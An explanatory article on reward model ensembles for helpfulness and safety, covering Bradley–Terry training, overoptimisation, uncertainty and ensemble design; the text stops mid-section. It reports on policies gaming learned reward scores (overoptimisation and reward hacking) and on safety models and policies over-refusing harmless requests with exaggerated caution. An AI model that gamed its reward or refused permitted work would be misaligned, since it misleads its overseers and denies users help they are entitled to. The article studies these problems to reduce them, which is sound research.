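# Reward model ensembles for safety and helpfulness: what to do where the scores disagree

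## Reward models, ensembles and the two scores

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on judgements, from people or another AI system, about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores in place of further judgements because they could not consult the judges about the millions of responses that training involves. The policy is the language model that developers train or sample from. Many developers keep separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and the two can disagree. For example, a complete answer to a dangerous request helps the person who asked but may harm somebody else. Each score is also only an estimate, and a single reward model gives little sign of how accurate it is. Some developers therefore train an ensemble, which is several reward models (its members) for the same score, and check how much the members differ.

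### From comparisons to a score

The usual training data are pairs. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To get from these marks to scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

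Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and in the second case the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong.

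Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small added linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. He also notes that only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same 73%, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. This becomes a problem when using five reward models instead of one, because each can have a different zero point.

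### Two ways of using the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy. For one response the reward becomes

score − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy).

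With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact solution to the trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. The penalty therefore limits how much the score can change the policy, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies that response's probability, before rescaling, by about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

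In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. This also moves the distribution of final answers away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so moving further from the starting policy takes many more samples.

### When the score rises and quality falls

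Both methods search for high scores, and a high score can come from a good response or from a mistake in the reward model. Overoptimisation is training or selection that keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong measure of quality.

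For years the evidence for this was mostly anecdotal, since tracking true quality takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any response without new human labels, they could track both the proxy score and the "true" score.

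The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) after best-of-n and d(α − β log d) after reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the penalty's). The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it at 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both helped, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance whatever their size. The KL penalty halted the policy sooner, much as stopping training early would, but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. The researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings.

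They suspected two main causes, noise and unfamiliar responses. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, then half of every gain in the score is noise. That slows the improvement in true quality but can't reverse it. They attributed the fall itself mainly to unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers are always better among the pairs that annotators compare, the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those pairs, and the rule no longer holds for them.

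The models in that experiment are now several generations old, but researchers still use its set-up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, to learn how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the best possible gain by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit the square-root-of-log curve very closely, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost equally well. The exact form is therefore less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish steeply. Developers also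 cannot avoid overoptimisation by training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly from the comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

A gold model is still a reward model, so Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators mark and what people actually want. They listed this as their main limitation, and for safety that gap may be the larger worry.

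### Why several reward models

If unfamiliar responses cause the damage, it would help to be able to identify them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build an ensemble, which is to train the same model on the same data several times (five in the paper) with different random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the added scoring layer and the order of the examples. The members' scores should be close where the data determine what the score should be, and should differ more where the data leave it open, because each member extrapolates differently.

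Experiments partly support this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, at several sizes. The models' accuracy varied little on held-out examples of the kind they had trained on, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points or less for every task and size. But on the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models built from separately pretrained language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

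Member disagreement is the spread of the scores that an ensemble's members give to one response, usually measured by the standard deviation. For example, five members might score one response 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8, and another 2.6, −0.7, 1.9, 0.1 and 1.1. Both average 1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and 1.33 for the second, so a cautious developer would trust the second average much less. A pessimistic score accounts for disagreement, for instance by taking the lowest member's score or by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean. Two groups found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, though they differ on how completely.

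The spread can also be small when every member is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that doesn't answer the user but that all the members rate highly. This is a shared error, meaning that all members are wrong in the same direction, so the spread doesn't reveal it. Members that share training data, and often a pretrained model, can easily make such errors.

### Too little data, or people who differ

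Uncertainty about a preference can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data one collects, and with preferences, much of it comes from people wanting different things. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, gives the standard way to split the total variance of an ensemble's prediction into the two. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' predictions, and the aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the members predict.

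Suppose every member predicts a 50% chance that a judge prefers A. The members agree that judges split evenly, so the epistemic part of the variance is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic, because the ensemble has not learned what judges prefer, and only 0.09 is aleatoric.

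An ensemble's spread therefore tracks only epistemic uncertainty. If 60% of a large population of annotators prefer response A to response B, then with enough data every member should learn a score difference of about 0.41, the value the Bradley–Terry formula gives for 60%. The spread on that pair then shrinks toward zero, even though 40% of annotators still prefer B.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels in two preference datasets and found real disagreement about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They sorted a sample by hand and traced most of the disagreement to vague prompts and differences of taste over things like length and format, and a minority to plain errors. Some of the cases bear directly on safety. One prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing a government.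 One response refused and the other complied, and annotators split over which was better.

Ordinary reward models don't capture these splits well. Developers often reduce several annotators' labels to the majority's choice before training, so a three-to-one vote looks unanimous. But Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every label were nearly as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. They also tested whether a small gap between the scores of the two responses could identify contested pairs. Their measure was the chance that a contested pair ranks as more doubtful than an agreed one. Standard models scored slightly below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Models that predict a distribution of ratings for each response did better but still not well, reaching 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other.

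Later work measures disagreement within an ensemble separately from disagreement among annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several annotators' labels for each comparison to train a reward model that outputs a standard deviation along with its score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates one uncertainty from the spread within an ensemble and another from the spread of human ratings. More labels will help reduce the ensemble's uncertainty, but where human raters disagree, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

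### Helpfulness and safety as separate scores

A single score is also a poor summary of preferences, which have many dimensions, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes. An annotator choosing between a full answer to a dangerous request and a polite refusal must weigh usefulness against harm, and the label records only the choice. Developers can keep this trade-off visible by asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately and training a reward model for each, as Meta did for Llama 2. The helpfulness score estimates how useful a response is, and the safety score estimates how free of harm it is. Higher is better for both. Some developers instead train a cost model, a safety model whose output rises with harm, so lower is better.

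With an ensemble for each score, two quite different things can go wrong, and both look like disagreement.

Member disagreement occurs within one ensemble. For example, a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the policy gives a detailed answer. The helpfulness members all score it near 1.5, while the safety members score it 1.4, −0.9, 1.1, −0.6 and 0.5. The safety scores average 0.3, but they vary too much to show that the answer is mildly safe. A pharmacist or a few hundred more labelled examples might settle whether it is safe.

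Objective conflict occurs when the same response scores high on one goal and low on the other. For example, a user asks for help in seriously injuring someone, and the policy fully complies. The helpfulness members all score the response near 2.1, and the safety members all score it near −2.4. Because the members within each ensemble agree, more labels would only confirm both scores. The developer needs a rule for which goal takes priority.

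Both kinds of disagreement can occur together. For example, a response may score high on helpfulness while its scores from the safety models range from acceptable to dangerous. A developer then needs a rule for which objective takes priority and a rule for handling uncertainty about safety.

Developers first train the ensemble members and put their scores on one scale, since otherwise the scores may differ only because their zero points differ. They can then measure how much the members disagree and aggregate each ensemble's scores into a single number. Next, they combine the helpfulness and safety numbers into a training reward or a limit, and decide what the system does when safety remains in doubt. Finally, they check the finished rule for harmful answers that it lets through and for over-refusal, which is declining requests that the policy could have answered safely.

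## When a response scores high on helpfulness and low on safety

While training its Llama 2 language models, Meta found that the objectives of helpfulness and safety could conflict. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this by plotting the helpfulness and safety scores of responses from Meta's safety test set, with separate plots for responses that annotators had labelled safe and unsafe. Some of the unsafe responses scored high on helpfulness and low on safety, while some of the safe responses scored high on safety and low on helpfulness.

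The paper's appendix also gives both scores for individual responses, including these:

| Request | Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up | General account, with a warning that they are illegal | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| How to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast | Personal insults | 0.05 | 0.65 |
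| The same | Personal insults, with a longer reminder that they are jokes | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The same | Partial refusal, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| The same | Refusal with general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Play a woman with strong opinions about pizza | Harmless answer in character | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| The same | Refusal | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to a raw reward-model score of zero. Touvron and colleagues picked the Ponzi and car examples to illustrate the conflict, so they don't show how common such conflicts are.

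The roast answers come from versions of the policy that Meta trained with increasing shares of its safety data. With 1% or 10% of the data, the policy wrote insults. With 25%, it began by refusing but then offered some gentler jokes. Its safety score rose to 0.91, and its helpfulness score fell by less than 0.2. With all the data, it wrote no jokes, and its helpfulness score fell by another 0.10 for almost no gain in safety. Most of the conflict therefore came from the insults, and the policy could avoid much of it by answering the same request differently.

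Small differences between safety scores are unreliable. Meta's safety model ranked pairs correctly 94.3% of the time when one response was safe and the other unsafe. Its accuracy was 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between 0.05 and 0.18 for two sets of insults is therefore weak evidence that one is less harmful, while the jump to 0.91 is much stronger.

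### The case for separate models

The Ponzi account and the car refusal have average scores of 0.595 and 0.575. A developer who kept only the average would rate the two responses nearly equal, even though one is a full answer that Meta considered unsafe and the other is a refusal. Separate scores keep this difference visible. Separate models also let annotators follow different instructions for each goal.

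Touvron and colleagues also trained two reward models for the sake of accuracy. A single model would have to learn both which response is better and which prompts are attempts to provoke harm, and they thought the tension between helpfulness and safety might make it less accurate. They tested each model on both helpfulness and safety comparisons. The figures in brackets cover only the pairs where annotators marked one response as significantly better.

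| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% (80.7%) | 62.8% (89.9%) |
| Safety | 56.2% (64.6%) | 64.5% (94.3%) |

Each model did best on its own goal, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind the safety model on safety. One likely reason is that Meta had included safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data. The table doesn't include a single model trained for both goals, which would be the most important comparison.

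Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had made that comparison a year earlier, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained reward models on about 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of safety data from none to all. Models trained for one goal did far worse than chance on the other, which means they had learned preferences that were often the reverse of what the other goal required. Models trained on a mixture did well on both goals, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers gave safety errors ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Elsewhere in the paper, they warned against extrapolating from small models.

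That warning applies to the most detailed recent study of the question, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each language model, they built reward models for helpfulness only, for safety only (which they call harmlessness) and for both, with three random seeds each. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, from Bai and colleagues' work, and tested them on 17 sets of helpfulness comparisons and eight sets of safety comparisons.

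Researchers measured what mixed training loses by taking the test items that at least one single-goal model got right and calculating the share that the mixed model also got right. This share, which they call retention, averaged 0.62 on the safety tests and 0.57 on the helpfulness tests. It was high for simple behaviour, reaching 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. It fell to about 0.24 on some sets where the worse response looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction.

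Retention exaggerates the loss, though, because two single-goal models with opposite biases will get almost every item right between them, and hardly any single model could match that. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easier to interpret. With the largest SmolLM2 model, the mixed version scored 73.2%, against 74.5% for the helpfulness-only version and 73.8% for the safety-only version, each tested on the kind of data it had trained on. With the smallest, the figures were 64.4%, 70.3% and 70.6%. The accuracy lost by mixing thus fell from about six points to about one as the model grew, in line with Bai and colleagues' result, although the GPT-2 models showed no such steady trend. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even where they ranked two responses correctly, and this gives training a weaker signal.

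Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. For each single-goal model, they picked the 10% of neurons (the network's internal units) that were most active on that goal's data. About half of the neurons picked for either goal appeared in both sets, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the safety tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found only in the safety set, or only in the helpfulness set, lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice the size of either of the other groups, which is too small a difference to account for the gap.

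Shared neurons could serve both goals, or the goals could be competing for them. To find out, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on the safety tests was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which is consistent with competition. On the helpfulness tests it was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. The evidence for competition comes mainly from eight test sets and small models.

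A large enough reward model may be able to learn both helpfulness and safety with little loss of accuracy. But if it gave a response a middling score, readers still couldn't tell whether the response was unhelpful or unsafe. This is a better reason to use separate models than accuracy is, because it applies at any model size.

Larger reward models might also seem to show a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 reward models, including general language models acting as judges, on 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. It ranked the ten best models separately on each goal and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. The paper concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

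But picking the ten best by overall score can produce a negative correlation by itself, because a model that judges safety poorly gets into the top ten only if it judges helpfulness very well, and vice versa. Across all 19 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of about +0.67, so models that judge one goal well usually judge the other well too. Neither correlation shows how often the two scores conflict on the same response, since both compare reward models with one another. Zhou and colleagues also found that even the best models were uneven across types of harm, and that all were generally weak on privacy and intellectual property, so a safety score is less trustworthy in those two areas.

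### When the safety score is a false alarm

A low safety score may be wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova's safety-only models learned to score refusals higher whether or not the request was harmful. Two of their test sets contain harmless prompts that sound alarming, for which the reward model should score a proper answer above a refusal. The safety-only models did so for only 11.56% of the items in one set and 5.76% in the other, while the helpfulness-only models did so for more than 91% in both. Where refusing was correct, the safety-only models were almost always right (98.7% of the time on one set).

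When a request sounds alarming but is innocent, a low score from a safety model trained this way is usually a false alarm. False alarms would be less common in ordinary use, because the researchers who built these tests chose prompts likely to mislead. Developers can also reduce false alarms by changing the training data. Meta drew 10% of its safety model's training data from helpfulness comparisons and found that this especially improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

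An ensemble wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. On the set with the 5.76% average, the safety-only models built on GPT-2 Large scored 3.2% and those built on SmolLM2's largest model scored 4.4%, with little variation between seeds. If a developer combined the two families, the ensemble's members would nearly always make the same mistake, probably because of the data they all trained on.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited that data. They read roughly 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that annotators had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because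 the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on such pairs can correctly learn that nonsense is better than a dangerous answer, but it sees few examples of a response that is both safe and useful.

A pair of harmful responses can teach a reward model which one is worse, but it doesn't set the score at which responses become acceptable, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. To address this, Meta also collected safe and unsafe labels and added a term to the training loss that uses them. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of unsafe responses that the safety model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. This figure doesn't include false alarms, which a developer would have to count separately on safe responses.

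At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. They thought that a plain "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good safety score, and much easier to learn than being helpful. They wanted the policy to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But their annotators had been picking the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few good examples of this for the policy to learn from.

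A model can also mistake harmless text for unsafe text because of its wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is an ordinary programming question. Llama 2's appendix includes a question about the taste of a dessert with a sexual name. Two answers that wrongly but harmlessly described it as a savoury dish received safety scores of 0.53 and 0.47, while an answer that took the name literally and discussed sex scored 0.73.

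More recent judges can also be overcautious. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) had a language model compare four responses to a harmless request and told it to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases. The model still ranked the refusal second, ahead of two attempted answers. Those two answers were flawed because they didn't use the files the user had supplied, but the paper interprets the ranking as a sign of leftover caution.

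### Sorting the cases

A response with a high helpfulness score and a low safety score may be a true conflict, or the safety model, the helpfulness model or both may be wrong. In a true conflict, both scores are right, and giving the user what they asked for would cause harm. If only the safety model is wrong, the response is useful and harmless. If only the helpfulness model is wrong, the response is both harmful and useless, such as a long, confident medical answer that gives the wrong dose. The developer can reject such a response without losing any real helpfulness.

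It helps to check first whether the request is harmful. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on records of real conversations, used a language model to check whether each response was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This separates justified refusals from over-refusals. Checking the request also helps when the response is an answer, because a low safety score is more likely to be wrong if the request is plainly innocent. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a verdict from GPT-5-mini, which checks for refusals. The response still needs to be checked too, since an answer to an innocent question can give a dangerously wrong dose, and an answer to a harmful request may contain nothing dangerous.

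People can then judge the response's safety and usefulness separately, without seeing either score. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate human labels for the two goals, reports that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 62.39% of the time when ranking responses by helpfulness and 60.91% when ranking them by harmlessness. A yes-or-no question about safety is therefore better for sorting responses than a ranking, although one annotator's answer is still not enough for a doubtful case.

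Rewording requests helps find errors in a safety model. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests language models with groups of requests that have the same intent but different wording, to see whether a small change turns an answer into a refusal. A developer could test a safety model in a similar way by rewording the request and keeping the response's content the same. If "kill a process" gets a low score and "stop a process" a high one, the model is reacting to the word. If both scores are low, the test is less conclusive, because the model may have learned to penalise the whole subject.

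The developer can also edit the response and score it again. In a true conflict, removing the steps that would enable harm should raise the safety score and lower the helpfulness score, because the user wanted those steps. If changing the tone or a few words raises the safety score while the advice stays the same, the original low score is more likely to be a false alarm. People still need to check the edited response, since both scores may also change with its length or style.

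A response can get a high helpfulness score because it looks helpful, even when it isn't. On three sets of pairs in which the worse response looks better, Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models picked the better response only 21% to 23% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. To find such errors, someone has to check whether the response works by running the code, checking the facts or comparing the answer with the instructions.

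The safety-only models scored between 65% and 74% on the same three sets, and Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that safety training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. A simpler possible explanation is that these models just give higher scores to responses that look less helpful. On an easy set of ordinary instructions, they scored the better response higher only 18% of the time. Scoring this way would give the right answer whenever the worse response looks more helpful. A low safety score is therefore poor evidence that the helpfulness model has made a mistake.

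These checks don't fully settle the Ponzi example. Explaining how organisers set up a scheme could help a fraudster, but the answer is general and would also help someone recognise a fraud. Meta treated it as unsafe, which makes this a true conflict, but another developer could reasonably call the 0.21 safety score a false alarm. To sort such cases consistently, reviewers need a written standard for how much detail is too much, and the safety model's training labels should follow it.

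## Training the ensemble and putting its scores on one scale

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, so the developer first has to decide what will differ between them. The options vary greatly in cost:

| What differs | Training for k members | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | k fine-tunings | k models |
| Data sample | k fine-tunings, each on a different sample | k models |
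| Pretraining seed | k pretrainings and k fine-tunings | k models |
| Base model | k fine-tunings, if the base models already exist | k models |
| Adapter and head | One full fine-tuning, then k small ones | k passes through one stored model |
| Head only | One full fine-tuning, then k very small ones | One pass |

### Training separate models

The simplest choice is to change the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues did. This needs no extra data or base models, but every member starts from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this reduces variety. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The pretrained models differed only in random seed. On the dialogue task, two of the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) ranked the same response first out of 16 in 55% of cases when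 they shared a pretrained model, and in 44% when they didn't.

Reward models from the same pretraining run also share more of their overestimates. When one of the largest summarisation models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice on average 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the choice 1.96 points higher, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points higher. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have revealed 0.25 points of the overestimate, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by models from different pretraining runs.

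Ensembles that vary the pretraining seed are more diverse than those that vary only the fine-tuning seed, and they also performed better. But pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning, and few developers could afford to repeat it for a large model. A cheaper option is to fine-tune existing base models from different developers, since their pretraining already differs.

How much averaging reward models helps depends on how different their errors are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the errors of small language models on rough numerical estimates. On three of its four datasets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. If reward models behaved similarly, averaging five whose errors correlate at 0.9 would reduce the error variance by only 8%, compared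 with 32% at a correlation of 0.6. At 0.9, even an unlimited number of models could reduce it by no more than 10%.

The correlation between reward models' errors may differ from one ensemble to another, so developers should measure it for their own. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends doing this on responses that the optimised policy can produce, and warns against assuming that models are independent because they have different names or providers. The measurement requires human labels for a sample of those responses, since an error is the difference between a model's score and the correct one.

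Members can also train on different data. In bootstrapping, each member gets a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, which contains about 63% of the distinct pairs. The members then learn from different labelling mistakes, but each has fewer distinct comparisons to learn from. Bootstrapping doesn't help with errors that run through the whole dataset, which probably explain why Tanwar and Atanasova's safety-only models favoured refusals. Training some members on a second dataset from other annotators might expose such an error. But if the two groups of annotators define harm differently, some of the disagreement between members' scores will come from the definitions rather than the response.

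### Sharing one model

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares an ensemble of separate models with two designs that use fewer parameters. In the first, the members share a language model and each has its own scoring head, the small layer that produces the score. In the second, each member also has a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the shared weights fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to them. If the language model has M parameters, a head L and an adapter A, then k members need k(M + L) parameters as separate models, M + kL with heads only, and M + kL + kA with adapters. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, three members would need about 21 billion parameters as separate models, barely more than 7 billion with heads only, and about 7.2 billion with adapters, if each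 adapter adds 1%.

Adapters alone worked poorly because the base model had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the whole model with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained separate adapters and heads on another. In best-of-n sampling, adapters and separate models gave the best results. In reinforcement learning, they couldn't load three separate reward models at once, and adapters did better than heads alone. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the average scores were 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with heads only. The reported uncertainties were 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap is only weak evidence that adapters are better.

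Training several heads on one shared model takes the least compute and disk space of the options. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, spent 51 hours training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one head. They then froze the model, attached nine more heads and trained all ten in 7 hours. This second stage ran for half as many steps, so each step took roughly a quarter of the time. The ensemble took up 9.34 GB on disk, compared with about 90 GB for ten complete models.

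But heads on a frozen model have little room to differ. They all receive the same internal representation of a response, so if it leaves out whatever makes the response harmful, no head can recover it. Training a linear head on comparisons is also a convex problem, so it has no separate local optima. Wherever the data determine the answer, heads trained on the same comparisons for long enough will converge on the same scores. Their remaining differences come from random starting values that training hasn't overwritten, so the spread in their scores depends partly on when the developer stops training.

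Some evidence on the drawbacks of sharing a network comes from robotics, where *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a robot's movements. Replacing five heads on a shared network with five separately trained networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0, but the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters. When the two ensembles were the same size, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, which was too small to confirm with the test used.

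Adapters can also end up too alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that a lack of diversity was the cause. They stacked one of the two thin matrices from every adapter into a tall matrix. If all the adapters are identical, the tall matrix has no higher rank (number of independent rows) than one adapter's matrix, and the rank rises as they become more different. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so training instead favours a higher ratio of the tall matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. For two adapters with one row each, both of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

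Zhai and colleagues report that this improved the uncertainty estimates. But members with different weights can still give the same scores, because the rest of the adapter can cancel the difference. A developer should check how much the members' scores vary on unfamiliar responses.

Weight averaging goes further and merges the members into one model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes the best-known version, WARM, as averaging the weights of several reward models that start from the same initial model but train with different settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averaged six models for a comparison, following the recommendation of WARM's developers. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so the developer can no longer see whether the members disagreed. Seeing that would require keeping the original models and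 running them all, which takes the extra compute that averaging saves. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share, and in *Alignment Tampering*'s experiments WARM did not stop the policy from amplifying such a bias.

### Model size and starting point

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one with 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model and one with eight adapters. The third switches off random parts of one model 20 times and measures how much the score changes, and the fourth calculates the uncertainty of a single linear head with a formula. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They ranked the methods with a score that favours confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

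Model size and starting point mattered most, and no method was best throughout. The researchers started either from general Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They gave higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. Methods that keep the language model frozen benefited most from this earlier training, because they can't improve the model's internal representations. When they started from the general models, these methods did worse than the adapters and the random switching-off, which both retrain the language model.

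Larger models ranked higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident errors fell. At the largest size, 32 billion parameters, the ensemble of heads on the general model became unstable, and the error in its confidence bounds rose sharply. The comparison of sizes is incomplete because the adapter and random switching-off methods were too computationally demanding to test above 4 billion parameters.

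The Skywork models were trained on roughly 95 to 420 times as many comparisons as the three datasets contain, so their advantage probably comes largely from extra data. Starting from one strong reward model therefore makes sense for accuracy, but every member will inherit its mistakes. For a safety ensemble, starting from two or more reward models with different training data would be safer. *RewardUQ* doesn't test that approach, or whether its better uncertainty estimates lead to a better policy.

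### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Even well-trained members may appear to disagree when they predict the same choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Each member can therefore have its own zero point, which can change from prompt to prompt. For example, one member may score every response to one prompt 3 points higher than another member does, and every response to the next prompt 2 points lower, while both predict exactly the same choices.

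Suppose three safety members score three responses to one prompt. Response B is a standard refusal.

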